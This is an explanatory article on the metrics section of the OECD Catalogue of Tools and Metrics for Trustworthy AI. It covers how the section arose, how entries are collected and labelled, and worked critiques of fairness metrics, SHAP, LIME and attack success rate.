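# The metrics section of the OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI

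## What the metrics section is and how it came about

The metrics section of the OECD Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI ("the Catalogue") is a public online list of ways to measure whether an AI system is fair, robust, explainable, secure and so on. Many entries centre on a mathematical formula. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the Catalogue on OECD.AI, its AI policy website. The Catalogue is meant for "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. The OECD hosts the entries but does not endorse them.

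### What counts as trustworthy

In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a trustworthy system is one that respects the OECD AI Principles. The OECD's members and several other countries adopted these in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed them a month later. They were the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Five of them concern AI systems and the people behind them:

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
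- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People affected by a system should be able to understand an outcome and challenge it, which the OECD files under transparency and explainability.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- The people and organisations that build and run them should be accountable for their working properly.

Another five are recommendations to governments on matters such as research investment and labour-market transitions, and they have little relevance to a developer choosing a test.

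The metrics section's introductory text is narrower than this definition. In it, the OECD presents metrics as a way to help make a system "fair, accurate, explainable, transparent, robust, safe, or secure". This list adds accuracy, which is not one of the Principles, and omits inclusive growth, well-being and accountability. The omissions are probably deliberate, since accountability concerns who is responsible for a system when it fails, which cannot be determined from a model's outputs.

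### Tools, metrics and use cases

In the Catalogue, a tool is almost anything that helps make AI trustworthy, from program code to guidelines and staff workshops. One entry in the list of tools, dated 6 November 2026, is a 13-point checklist for companies in Qatar that use AI with personal data.

Strictly speaking, a metric is a formula or procedure that turns a property of an AI system or its data into a number. One metric in the OECD catalogue compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones. Suppose men make up 54% of the people a system rejects and 68% of those it accepts. By this metric, men face no disparity, because their share of the rejected is smaller than their share of the accepted. If everyone else is a woman, women make up 46% of the rejected and 32% of the accepted, a gap of 14 percentage points against them. A developer can track that gap across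 versions of the system.

The Catalogue uses the word "metric" more loosely than this. The OECD writes of "metrics and methodologies" and says they "often" take the form of formulas, which allows for entries that yield no single number. It is also inconsistent about what a metric can do. The Catalogue's general description says metrics "can ensure" that a system is fair or safe, while the introduction to the metrics section says they "can help to ensure" it. The weaker wording is right, because computing the 14-point gap does nothing to close it.

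A metric use case shows a metric applied in a particular context, often through a research paper. The OECD's submission form requires contributors to first select the metric that the use case illustrates. One healthcare use case is listed under a metric for comparing how a system treats different subpopulations. The OECD's summary of it begins with the concern that an existing medical AI model may make biased decisions. Tools also have use cases, but these are users' accounts of working with a tool, with advice for other users.

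The line between tools and metrics is less clear in practice than in these definitions. Software that computes a metric counts as a tool, but the Catalogue also lists some measuring schemes as tools. In June 2026 the OECD added two of these: a benchmark from the software company Salesforce that scores AI agents on accuracy, cost, speed, safety and sustainability, and a scheme for rating the energy efficiency of AI models. Either could have been listed as a metric, so someone looking for a way to measure a property is better off searching both halves of the Catalogue.

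### A framework for tools

The Catalogue began as a plan to list tools, with no separate section for metrics. In early 2020 the OECD set up a network of AI experts from government, business, labour unions, academia and the technical community. One of its working groups, chaired by a US government delegate, a Microsoft director and an IBM executive, worked on how to put the Principles into practice.

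The group began with a survey in June 2020 that drew 75 submissions, just over half from companies. The submissions were hard to compare. Some were toolkits for detecting bias or guidelines for managing risk, some were AI applications built for a purpose such as fraud prevention, and others were reports that raised an issue but offered little practical help. According to the OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, the group decided to include only tools that other people could adopt.

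The result was the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), published that June. It contains a framework for describing any tool along seven dimensions:

- what the tool is;
- where it comes from;
- what type it belongs to;
- its scope, including its intended users and the stage of an AI system's life that it addresses;
- which of the Principles it serves;
- how easy it is to adopt, given its cost, its maturity and the skills it needs;
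- what incentives there are to use it, such as expected benefits or an enforcement mechanism.

With tools described in this way, a small company could look for, say, a free technical tool that deals with fairness while a model is being built, but could not find out whether the tool was any good. The OECD stated that the framework did not assess quality or completeness.

The types of tool in the framework range from software toolkits and technical standards to collective agreements and training programmes, but they do not include metrics. Metrics appear in the report only as parts of tools. The report includes IBM's AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit with roughly 70 metrics for detecting bias and 10 algorithms for reducing it. It also includes a LinkedIn toolkit because it measures fairness under many competing definitions. Each toolkit is a single item in the framework, so a developer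 who found AI Fairness 360 this way would still have had to choose among some 70 metrics without guidance from the OECD.

The working group planned to turn the framework into a live database over 2021 and 2022, open to submissions from the organisations that make the tools, and to add use cases later. In its summary of the report, *From principles to practice*, the OECD said the database would be "available soon", but it took most of two years to appear.

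### Why metrics joined the tools

In March 2022 the project was still about tools alone. *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI* (Wyckoff, 2022), a slide deck for a roundtable on AI regulation, called it the "Catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI". By 6 December the name included metrics. *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022), a deck Karine Perset presented for the OECD at the Lisbon Council think tank, has a slide titled "Catalogue of tools & metrics for trustworthy AI, with US NIST". NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's agency for measurement and standards.

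The OECD gives little explanation for the change. After the 2021 report, it had described the Principles as setting out the characteristics a trustworthy system should have, and had named the next challenge as "determining if an AI system promotes inclusive growth and the like". That is a measurement problem, which a list of tools addresses only indirectly. In the Catalogue, the OECD adds that practitioners find it hard to know which tools are most effective. They would probably need some measure of the outcome to judge this.

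Perset's slides use a bank's loan system to explain what an AI system is. The system takes in data on a person's profile and past loans, and on similar people, computes a credit score, and recommends granting or refusing a loan. The Principles require such a system to be fair, but they do not specify whether the bank's developers should compare approval rates or error rates between men and women, or the treatment of two applicants with nearly the same finances. These tests can give different answers, so developers need a definition of fairness precise enough to compute. A metric supplies one, although somebody still has to decide that it is the right one for loans.

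The United States and the European Union, which were working with the OECD, made the case most fully in the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). They issued it on 1 December 2022, five days before Perset's talk, through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the joint body in which they coordinate technology policy. The roadmap commits them to building a shared public repository of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness, with agreed criteria for what to include. They expected the repository to make risk measurements more uniform and transparent on both sides of the Atlantic, whatever laws each side passed. The roadmap also explains that accuracy, the usual measure of a model's quality, is not enough to show whether a system is acceptable to deploy, because that depends on where the system operates and what harms and benefits could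 follow there.

This argument supports having metrics besides accuracy. It also gives a reason not to read any of them in isolation, since what the two governments wrote about accuracy applies equally to a fairness score.

The OECD was already working on metrics before the roadmap, in which the two governments wrote that their repository "could augment the ongoing OECD efforts". Upload dates in the Catalogue also suggest this. The healthcare use case is dated 25 October 2022, and a use case for another metric in the OECD's list, about treating similar individuals similarly, is dated 1 November, both at least a month before the roadmap. The Catalogue did not simply become the transatlantic repository. *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), a European Commission report on a stakeholder event, still described a "shared hub of metrics, methodologies and tools" as a longer-term aim.

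### The launch

Perset's deck gave a provisional launch date of "December 2022 or January 2023", but the release came in March 2023, according to the OECD's *2023*, a review of its AI work that year. By the time of the review, the Catalogue held 700 tools and over 100 metrics.

It is harder to establish whether the public could see metrics in March or only some months later. Three things suggest that they were there from the start. The OECD was already using the longer name in December 2022, people were loading metric use cases that autumn, and in its review the OECD calls what it released in March the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics.

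None of this is conclusive. The OECD wrote the review at the end of the year, so it may have used the name current by then, and its count of 100 metrics is a year-end figure. An upload date shows when a record entered the database, but outsiders may not have been able to read it until later. Perset's deck is internally inconsistent, because its list of upcoming events includes the launch of a "catalogue of tools" without mentioning metrics.

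The metrics section was live by November 2023, the date of the earliest firm evidence from outside the OECD. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) cite the section's web page and describe its contents, including some metrics for AI-generated content. They regret that it has none for accountability. The section more likely went live in March, since the material was in preparation five months earlier, but the OECD's accounts do not settle the date.

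### The partners

The OECD credits a long list of partners. What each of them did is on record for only a few.

Perset's slide names NIST most prominently, in its title, and the European Commission is also on the list. Both institutions were also involved in the transatlantic roadmap, which they presented to stakeholders together. The OECD does not specify which metrics or methods, if any, either of them supplied to the Catalogue.

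Khullar announced in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the Hub, a British initiative, would supply AI standards from its database and add new ones as they appeared. The Catalogue classes standards as tools, so this enlarged its tools section, not its metrics section. A second British partner, the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, is a joint effort of government and industry that collects examples of businesses applying trustworthy-AI tools to real cases. The OECD describes no specific task for the remaining outside institutions, Partnership on AI and the Institute for Future Initiatives at the University of Tokyo.

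Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee and the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council, which represent outside interests at the OECD, help with a regular review in which organisations update their entries. In 2021, Business at OECD also began a project that used the OECD's database of tools to evaluate particular companies' AI systems, which suggests that some version of the database was in use well before the public launch.

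The last partner is Duke University's Ethical Technology Practicum. The OECD thanks the course and names four students, Amanda Booth, Anders Liman, Jacob Stotser and Nathan Gray, who worked under Professor Lee Tiedrich. Duke Law's *Ethical Technology Practicum* describes the spring 2022 course, in which a team of students helps an outside client organisation plan the ethical development of a technology. The OECD says the Catalogue "benefited greatly" from the partnership, but doesn't say whether the students worked on the tools, the metrics or the overall design.

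## How metrics are collected, described and linked

The OECD collects metrics for the Catalogue through an online submission form and by automatically retrieving them from a database of research papers. It does not state how many metrics came from each source or how many there are now. Its most recent total is "over 100", given in its review of 2023.

### The submission form

Anyone can submit a metric, whether or not they helped devise it. The OECD asks for a description of up to 1,000 words and at least one link to the metric's website, its main reference, or its code on GitHub or Hugging Face. Staff at the OECD Secretariat then review the submission.

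On its form for submitting metrics, the OECD defines a metric as a way of applying a trustworthy-AI tool to "a specific goal in a specific context". Its examples are the use of transparency tools for fraud prevention and of bias-mitigation tools for disease detection. These are applications of tools, and neither produces a number. A contributor who took the definition literally would submit a case study, and the demographic disparity formula, which compares a group's share of rejected and accepted applicants, would not qualify. The OECD then asks contributors for "an overview of the use case". It probably adapted the text from its form for tool use cases, since it invites images, graphs and charts in the same words on both forms.

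### What the review covers

The OECD writes in its general description of the Catalogue that the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", and it promises on the form for tools to vet each submission before publishing it. But the general description and the metric entries both end with a disclaimer that the tools and metrics are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

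The two statements are compatible if the Secretariat checks only the record. It might confirm that the link works and the description matches the source, and leave whoever devised the metric responsible for its merits. But the OECD does not draw this distinction, and "accuracy" is a strong word for such a limited check. A bank that chose a fairness metric because it was in an OECD catalogue would be relying on a judgement that the OECD says it has not made. The OECD makes this mistake more likely by claiming, including on its form for metric use cases, that metrics "can ensure" fairness or safety.

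### Automated retrieval

Automated collection depends on Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and to tables of their results. The OECD says it retrieves AI-related papers from the site's database, identifies the associated metrics and use cases, and publishes these in the Catalogue. ChatGPT fills in some fields, such as the OECD Principle that a metric serves and its intended sector.

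The OECD gathers software tools from GitHub in a similar way, but describes two safeguards that it does not mention for metrics. It takes only popular projects, judged by how many users have bookmarked or copied them, though it sets the bar at the 90th percentile in one paragraph and the 99th in another. It also reviews the labels ChatGPT gives to tools. It may well review the labels on metrics too, but its account describes no step between ChatGPT's labelling and publication. If ChatGPT labels a robustness metric as a fairness metric, a developer who searches under the robustness objective will miss it.

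Some of the labels on metric use cases are wrong. In one list of 20 use cases, uploaded between January and October 2025, all have the label "Recognition/object detection". The label suits a paper on tracking several moving objects at once, but not one on forecasting stock earnings or one on StarCoder2, a language model for writing code. Visitors can filter the Catalogue's lists, so all 20 may have the label because the list was filtered for it, but that would not explain why the earnings paper was given the label. The OECD does not say whether ChatGPT filled in this field.

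### The end of Papers with Code

Papers with Code started in 2018 as a community project and joined Facebook AI a year later, with an assurance that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource". It closed in July 2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) recounts this history and uses the closure to argue that journals should not leave the checking of published code to outside platforms.

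Accounts differ on how much of the site's data survived. The online-course company Coursera writes that it remains publicly available. López-Moreno and colleagues consider part of it impossible to recover fully, including historical tables of results and links to independent implementations of a paper's method, many of which third parties had contributed. These accounts can both be right if the surviving copies are incomplete. The archive is no longer updated, so it can supply the OECD with only old metrics.

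There are several candidates to replace it. Hugging Face took over part of its role and now runs a feed of popular papers linked to their code. But it records a narrower range of results than the old site, which accepted results reported on any platform. Hugging Face accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its own site and work with its evaluation software, and it doesn't automatically extract results tables from papers as the old site did. A forum post, *Reviving Papers with Code*, invites people to try a new site under the old name, and Hugging Face hosts a mirror of it.

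The OECD has named none of these as its new source. In July 2026, a year after the closure, it still described the automated route as relying on Papers with Code.

Records did continue to arrive for a while. Of the 20 use cases that the OECD labels as object detection, six are dated September or October 2025. However, five of the six repeat papers that the OECD had already uploaded in January, in the same order. One of the repeated papers introduces 14 datasets for testing the safety of language models in business tasks. The sixth use case, on dividing images into regions, has no duplicate among the 20, but there could be one slightly further back. The OECD seems to have gone through old material a second time. New metrics may have come from another source since then, but nothing the OECD has published about its process points to one.

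### Updating and removal

The OECD holds its regular review of entries twice a year. If nobody updates an entry for two years, the OECD removes it.

The removal rule makes more sense for software, which stops working when nobody maintains it, than for formulas. The Hellinger distance, a standard statistical measure in the metrics section, will not change in two years, so nobody has a reason to revise its entry. The OECD may have had tools in mind, since it writes of "initiatives" and the organisations behind them. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly it applies the rule to metrics, because an upload date shows when a record was added, not when it was last changed.

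The OECD has rewritten the entry for at least one metric, SHAP, which is a method for explaining a model's predictions. In an older version, the OECD used the language of a research abstract, calling SHAP "a new class of additive feature importance measures". In a later one, it first explains that SHAP measures how much each feature (an input such as a person's age or income) contributes to a prediction. This is an improvement for readers who have not read the SHAP paper.

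### What an entry contains

The headings vary somewhat from entry to entry. Between them, the metric entries have these fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Description | An account of the metric, often with a formula |
| Objective | The property the metric serves, such as fairness or robustness |
| Lifecycle stage | When in a system's life to use it, such as during development |
| Risk management stage | Which step in handling a risk it helps with, such as assessment |
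| Target users and target sector | Who might use it, and in what industry |
| Usage rights | The terms on which others may use it |
| References and links | Papers and outside websites or code |
| Popularity counts | Citations, and bookmarks ("stars") and copies ("forks") on GitHub |
| Trustworthy AI Relevance | A short case for why the metric serves its objectives |
| Related use cases | Records that show the metric in a context |

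The values in fields such as the objective link to other metrics with the same value, so it is easy to browse by property if the labels are right. The objectives go beyond the wording of the Principles. For example, the OECD files one metric under "Data Governance & Traceability".

Many descriptions are copied from research papers with little or no editing. The OECD's entry on *equal outcomes*, a fairness concept in health care, still contains the reference numbers "(34, 35)", which don't point to any source. The entry also describes a goal rather than a measurement. The weaker form of the goal is that a medical model benefits protected and non-protected groups similarly. The stronger form also requires the model to narrow the gap in outcomes between them. If a model lowers the death rate from 10% to 8% in one group and from 14% to 12% in another, it meets the weaker form because both rates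 fall by two percentage points, but it fails the stronger form because the gap is still four points. To turn the goal into a metric, a hospital would have to decide which outcomes to count, over what period, and how large a remaining gap to tolerate.

The popularity counts are also easy to misread. The OECD displays 18,717 citations for SHAP, which shows that researchers know the method well but does not help a developer judge whether it suits a particular model.

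### A software library filed as a metric

The entry on out-of-distribution generalisation shows that these fields can be only loosely related. The term refers to how well a model performs on data that differs from its training data. The OECD gives the example of image recognition, where the viewpoint, setting or surrounding clutter may have changed but a person with no special training could still classify the objects.

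The description covers Robustness Metrics, a software library for testing models that sort inputs into classes. The library comes with popular test sets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, both variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNetV2 contains newly gathered photographs, and ImageNet-C contains photographs degraded by effects such as blur and noise. The library also works with inputs other than images, provided the model produces "logits", the raw scores it gives each possible class before picking one.

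A developer could use the library to produce a metric. If a model correctly classifies 76% of ordinary test photographs and 40% of the degraded ones, the drop of 36 percentage points is a measure of its robustness to that kind of damage. But the developer could also report the 40% alone, or an average over several test sets, and the description does not identify any of these as the metric. The library belongs in the tools section of the Catalogue, because the OECD defines a tool to include any "instrument, method or resource" that helps put the Principles into practice.

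According to the relevance text, the metric addresses robustness and safety "by quantifying relevant system properties". The same phrase appears in the entries for at least two unrelated metrics, so it carries little information. The text adds that a system with better out-of-distribution generalisation is less likely to fail in new environments. That is true, but the benefit comes from improving the model, and running the library does not improve it.

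The entry's one related use case is dated 25 October 2022, the same day as the healthcare use case from the section's early months, so the OECD probably uploaded them together. It opens like the abstract of a general paper on the subject, with the observation that classic machine-learning methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. This opening is useful background on why the problem matters, but it doesn't describe how a company or laboratory used Robustness Metrics or what they did about the results.

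### Links to use cases and tools

Most of the metric use cases described so far are paper abstracts, as might be expected when software matches metrics to papers. The software finds studies that involve a metric, not users' accounts of whether it was helpful. Some of the abstracts do report practical tests. In one, which the OECD lists as a use case for an explanation method, researchers had people decide whether to trust a prediction, choose between models and improve an untrustworthy model. The OECD asks users of tools whether they tried other tools for the same purpose and how these compared. Answers to the same question about metrics would be valuable too, since many metrics measure the same property.

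It is less clear whether metrics link to tools within the Catalogue. The OECD describes internal links from tools to their use cases and from metrics to their use cases, but none between a metric and the tools that compute it. The links it requires on the metric form lead to outside websites, code or papers. Some metric entries may link to tools in the Catalogue anyway, but this does not appear to be part of the design. A developer who chooses demographic disparity would therefore have to follow the entry's outside links to find software for it, or search the list of tools separately.

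### Twenty entries compared

How many of the metrics are metrics in the strict sense? The fifth page of the OECD's listing has 20 entries, which fall roughly into four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas or scores for a particular property | 9 | Demographic disparity, RADio, α-Feature Importance, CLIPBERTScore, Data Shapley, Beta Shapley, Data Banzhaf, Surrogacy Efficacy Score, Partial Dependence Complexity |
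| Explanation methods | 6 | SHAP, LIME, LEMNA, COIN, ShapleyVIC, and a method for comparing the importance of variables across equally good models |
| General statistics | 2 | Log odds ratio, Hellinger distance |
| Research proposals | 3 | S.A.F.E., a study of social bias, a study of fairness in speaker verification |

The formulas specify what to compute. For example, α-Feature Importance is the smallest proportion of a model's features that account for a chosen share of the total importance. If at least three of ten features are needed to reach 80%, the value at that level is 0.3. Explanation methods such as LIME also produce numbers, but these are used to explain why a model behaved as it did, not to grade the model.

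General statistics can serve almost any objective. If a bank approves 80% of men and 60% of women, the Hellinger distance between the two sets of outcomes is about 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. The log odds ratio, which has no upper limit, is about 0.98. These numbers relate to fairness only because they compare men with women. The bank could use the same formulas to check whether this year's applicants differ from last year's.

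The boundaries between the kinds are debatable. Nearly all the formulas began as research proposals, and the table counts them as formulas because their descriptions give something to compute. Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf estimate how much each training example contributes to a model, and the OECD files Data Shapley partly under explainability. If those three and the Surrogacy Efficacy Score were counted as explanation methods, only five formulas would remain. The listing also shows only the start of each description, so the rest of the descriptions of the two bias studies may include a formula.

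The 20 entries on this page are not a random sample of the section. Similar entries are next to each other, including all three methods for valuing training data, which suggests that someone added them at the same time. Other pages could have a very different mix. Still, these 20 show that not everything listed in the metrics section is a formula for grading a system.

### S.A.F.E.

Most metrics in the OECD catalogue concern one property, but S.A.F.E. is a proposal to measure four at once: sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. Its catalogue entry broadens three of these to include robustness, privacy and accountability. According to the entry, S.A.F.E. works for any AI application.

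All four measures derive from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a country's income is distributed. They line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of total income that each portion of the line receives. S.A.F.E. applies the same idea to a model's outputs. Its accuracy measure, for example, shows how closely the model's ranking of cases matches their true order. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so the results are easy to combine.

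Combining scores may be easy, but it can hide important differences between models. Suppose one loan model scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for fairness, and another scores 0.7 for both. A simple average gives both models 0.7, although a regulator concerned about discrimination would prefer the second. Any way of combining the scores requires someone to decide how much accuracy is worth a given loss of fairness.

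The OECD describes S.A.F.E. at greater length in a second entry. There, sustainability means robustness to anomalous or manipulated data, and fairness means the absence of prediction bias across population groups. The relevance text does not match this description well. It covers only fairness and explainability, partly on the ground that both words are in the name, and it credits S.A.F.E. with checks the description does not mention, such as "equalized odds", a comparison of error rates between groups. Its writer, human or machine, seems to have relied on the name and general knowledge of the field. The OECD does not identify the writer, but its disclaimer, which attributes the metrics solely to their "originating authors", is hard to apply to this text.

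The second entry's popularity counts are also odd, with four citations but 7,100 GitHub stars. The stars may belong to a larger software project that the entry links to. The omission of robustness from the relevance text matters more to users. If the OECD's objective labels follow that text, a developer who searches for robustness metrics will not find this entry, even though robustness is one of the four things S.A.F.E. is supposed to measure.

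## What the listed metrics can and cannot measure

A metric with an exact formula can still mislead a developer who does not know what the formula leaves out. One example is demographic disparity, which is a group's share of those rejected minus its share of those accepted. The OECD illustrates this metric with figures from a case in which closer analysis reversed the result.

### Demographic disparity and its conditional version

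The gap of 14 percentage points (0.14) against women in the OECD's example comes from student admissions at Berkeley, which the OECD doesn't name. The OECD's text matches, word for word, the opening of *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. But it leaves out the rest of the page, where AWS explains that Berkeley accepted men at a higher rate overall, while a comparison within departments favoured women. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

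To guard against it, AWS recommends conditional demographic disparity. The developer divides the applicants into subgroups, such as departments, calculates the disparity (DD) in each, and takes an average weighted by the number of applicants (n) in each subgroup:

CDD = (n₁ × DD₁ + n₂ × DD₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose an employer has trainee posts in two departments and receives 200 applications:

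| | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Department B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Women are 60% of the people rejected (72 of 120) and 35% of those accepted (28 of 80), so the overall disparity is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. But department A accepts 60% of each sex, and department B accepts 20% of each. Women are 20% of both the rejected and the accepted in A, and 80% of both in B. The disparity in each department is 0, so the conditional disparity is also 0.

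A third measure is the ratio of the two acceptance rates, 0.28 ÷ 0.52 = 0.54. US agencies have long used this ratio in hiring cases. Under the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, as reprinted in EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer's ratio falls below this threshold. A smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small or a recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual. The guidelines also apply to selection for a particular job. If the posts in A and B are different jobs, the employer should calculate a separate ratio for each, and both ratios are 1.

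The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines that contain the rule are unlawful, and the federal personnel office, OPM, removed them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind them in November, effective January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The statute that lets workers sue over hiring practices with a disparate impact would remain in force.

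### Choosing what to condition on

All three results for the employer are correct. The overall disparity and the ratio compare all the women with all the men, while the conditional disparity compares only people who applied to the same department. The results differ because 80 of the 100 women applied to department B, which accepts one applicant in five.

Whether to hold that against the employer depends on why it happened. If the women preferred B's work, the employer seems to have treated the two sexes alike. If recruiters steered women towards B, the choice of department is part of the discrimination, and conditioning on it hides the problem. *Group Fairness Metrics* has a similar example about pay. Women earn less than men on average, but many of them work fewer hours, so equalising incomes would mean paying women more per hour. The difference in hours may justify some of the gap legally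 or ethically, but no formula can settle whether it does, because women may work fewer hours for reasons that are themselves unfair.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes conditional demographic disparity as a minimum standard for statistical evidence in EU discrimination cases, but not as a way to decide them. European judges interpret equality in context, which a fixed automated test cannot do.

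Its definition is also met if the disadvantaged group's share of the rejected exceeds its share of the accepted in any subgroup, whereas Amazon's averages the disparities across subgroups. Suppose two departments each receive applications from 50 men and 50 women. One accepts 30 men and 20 women, and the other accepts 20 men and 30 women. The disparities for women are 0.2 and −0.2, which average 0 even though each department favours one sex. A developer would need to look at the separate disparities as well as the average to see this.

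Software for calculating these metrics can also mislead. Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify, its service for calculating them, to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Difference in Conditional Rejection (DCR)*. A developer might turn to AIF360, IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, which has a function called "conditional demographic disparity". But by the formula in its documentation, this function averages over the protected groups themselves, with no separate condition such as department. If a bank approves all of 100 men and none of 100 women, the disparity is 1 for women and −1 for men, so the function returns 0. AWS's notation could be misread the same way, because its symbols for a subgroup's disparity don't include women.

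Even the plain version is hard to compare between systems because it depends on the size of the groups, and a small minority can fare very badly and still have a low disparity. If a bank approves 50% of men and 25% of women, the disparity for women is 0.27 with 100 applicants of each sex, but 0.09 with 180 men and 20 women. The ratio of approval rates is 0.5 in both cases.

### Fairness metrics that need outcome data

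Demographic disparity requires only a list of decisions and the group each person belongs to. Most fairness metrics in medicine also require the true outcome for each patient, such as whether they had the disease. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 papers, and 47 of the metrics need this kind of data.

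The OECD entry on *equal performance* covers several of these. One compares sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom a model flags. Another, equalised odds, adds specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone. A third compares positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are really ill. It would be natural to want all of them, but in general a model can't have them all when one group has more disease than another. For example:

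| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The model satisfies equalised odds, but more than half of its alerts in group 2 are false. If a disease is rarer in one group, equal error rates produce a lower predictive value for that group, because it has proportionally fewer true alerts and more healthy people who can trigger a false one. The exceptions are extreme, such as a model that never raises a false alarm.

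The hospital could demand more evidence before flagging someone in group 2. If the model then flagged 60 ill and 30 healthy patients there, the predictive value would rise to 67%, the same as in group 1. But sensitivity would fall to 60%, and the model would miss 40 ill patients in the group instead of 20.

The OECD entry sensibly advises choosing a metric according to the harm that errors would cause. Equal sensitivity matters most when the main danger is missing a patient, and equal specificity matters most when a false alarm leads to something harmful, such as an unnecessary biopsy. If predictive value is unequal, clinicians may learn that alerts for one group are often wrong and start to ignore them. The entry also warns that a developer can achieve equalised odds without helping anyone, by making the model less accurate for the better-served group.

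All of these metrics depend on the recorded outcomes being right. Matos and colleagues describe a US model that was supposed to predict patients' health needs but relied on their healthcare costs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, because costs also reflect who has access to care. A check against recorded costs could have missed this. When outcome labels reflect this kind of injustice, Matos and colleagues suggest that metrics that ignore the labels may be more appropriate. In lending, outcomes are missing for rejected applicants, because a bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

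*Equal outcomes*, the goal that patients in different groups benefit equally from a model, requires still more evidence. In its entry, the OECD calls this the most critical aspect of fairness but acknowledges that a model's effects on a protected group may be hard to know in advance. Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, because the recommended treatment may work less well in one group. Outcomes can also be equal when performance isn't, if clinicians make up for a poor model by watching the affected patients more closely. A developer can check equal performance before release, but to measure equal outcomes, a hospital has to follow patients after deployment and estimate how they would have fared without the model.

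### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME explain individual predictions and do not score how explainable a system is.

SHAP assigns each input feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a loan model gives an average score of 50 and one applicant gets 80. Her expected score is 60 given only her income and 54 given only her job tenure. Adding income first therefore credits 10 points to income and 20 to tenure, while adding tenure first credits 4 to tenure and 26 to income. SHAP averages the two orders, giving income 18 points and tenure 12, which add up to the difference of 30.

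This helps identify what drives a decision. The Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations* suggests comparing applicants' SHAP values to audit a loan model for fairness. But the 18 points describe one applicant's score, and a developer could calculate such values for a three-line formula or a huge neural network.

The values also depend on whom the developer compares the applicant with. Suppose a model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. Her income contributes +10 if the developer compares her with all applicants, who earn $30,000 on average, but −10 if the developer compares her only with successful applicants, who earn $50,000 on average. Both values are correct, but an applicant who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion about whether her income helped her.

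The OECD lists "feature independence" among the desirable properties that SHAP satisfies, which seems to be a mistake. Whether features such as applicants' income and job tenure are independent depends on the applicants, not on the explanation method. Some common ways of estimating SHAP values assume that features are independent, and the estimates can be inaccurate when they aren't.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simpler model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simpler model then shows which features mattered. The OECD's claim that this allows LIME to "accurately capture" how the original model decides in that region is too strong. Suppose a loan model adds 20 points once income reaches $40,000, and an applicant earns $38,000. If LIME varies her income by up to $1,000, the score never changes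 and income appears irrelevant. If it varies her income by up to $10,000, income appears important. The developer chooses the range, and there is no obviously correct choice.

The OECD describes a use case in which people used explanations to judge and improve models. It is based on experiments on LIME, some of them simulated. This evidence is useful because explanations are only valuable if they help someone. A developer would still need to check whether the explanations for a particular model still hold when the settings change. The OECD's popularity counts for the two methods are also suspect, because it lists identical numbers of citations, GitHub stars and forks for both.

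Some entries are meant to score explainability. One, on local feature importance, takes how much each feature contributes to each prediction and reduces this to a single number for the model's complexity, using a model in which all features contribute equally as the benchmark. A model that relies on two features out of 50 is usually easier to describe than one that relies on all of them. But one of the two might be a credit score bought from another company that calculates it by a secret method. The model would look simple by this measure, but a rejected applicant would still lack what the OECD Principles call for, which is the ability to understand the decision and challenge it.

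### Attack success rate

The formula for attack success rate, which measures how well a system resists people trying to make it misbehave, is short:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ total attempts × 100%

The OECD entry does not specify how to count repeated attempts at the same goal, which can greatly change the result. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In 50 attempts it is about 92%, so the 5% figure greatly understates the risk for a system that anyone can query as often as they like.

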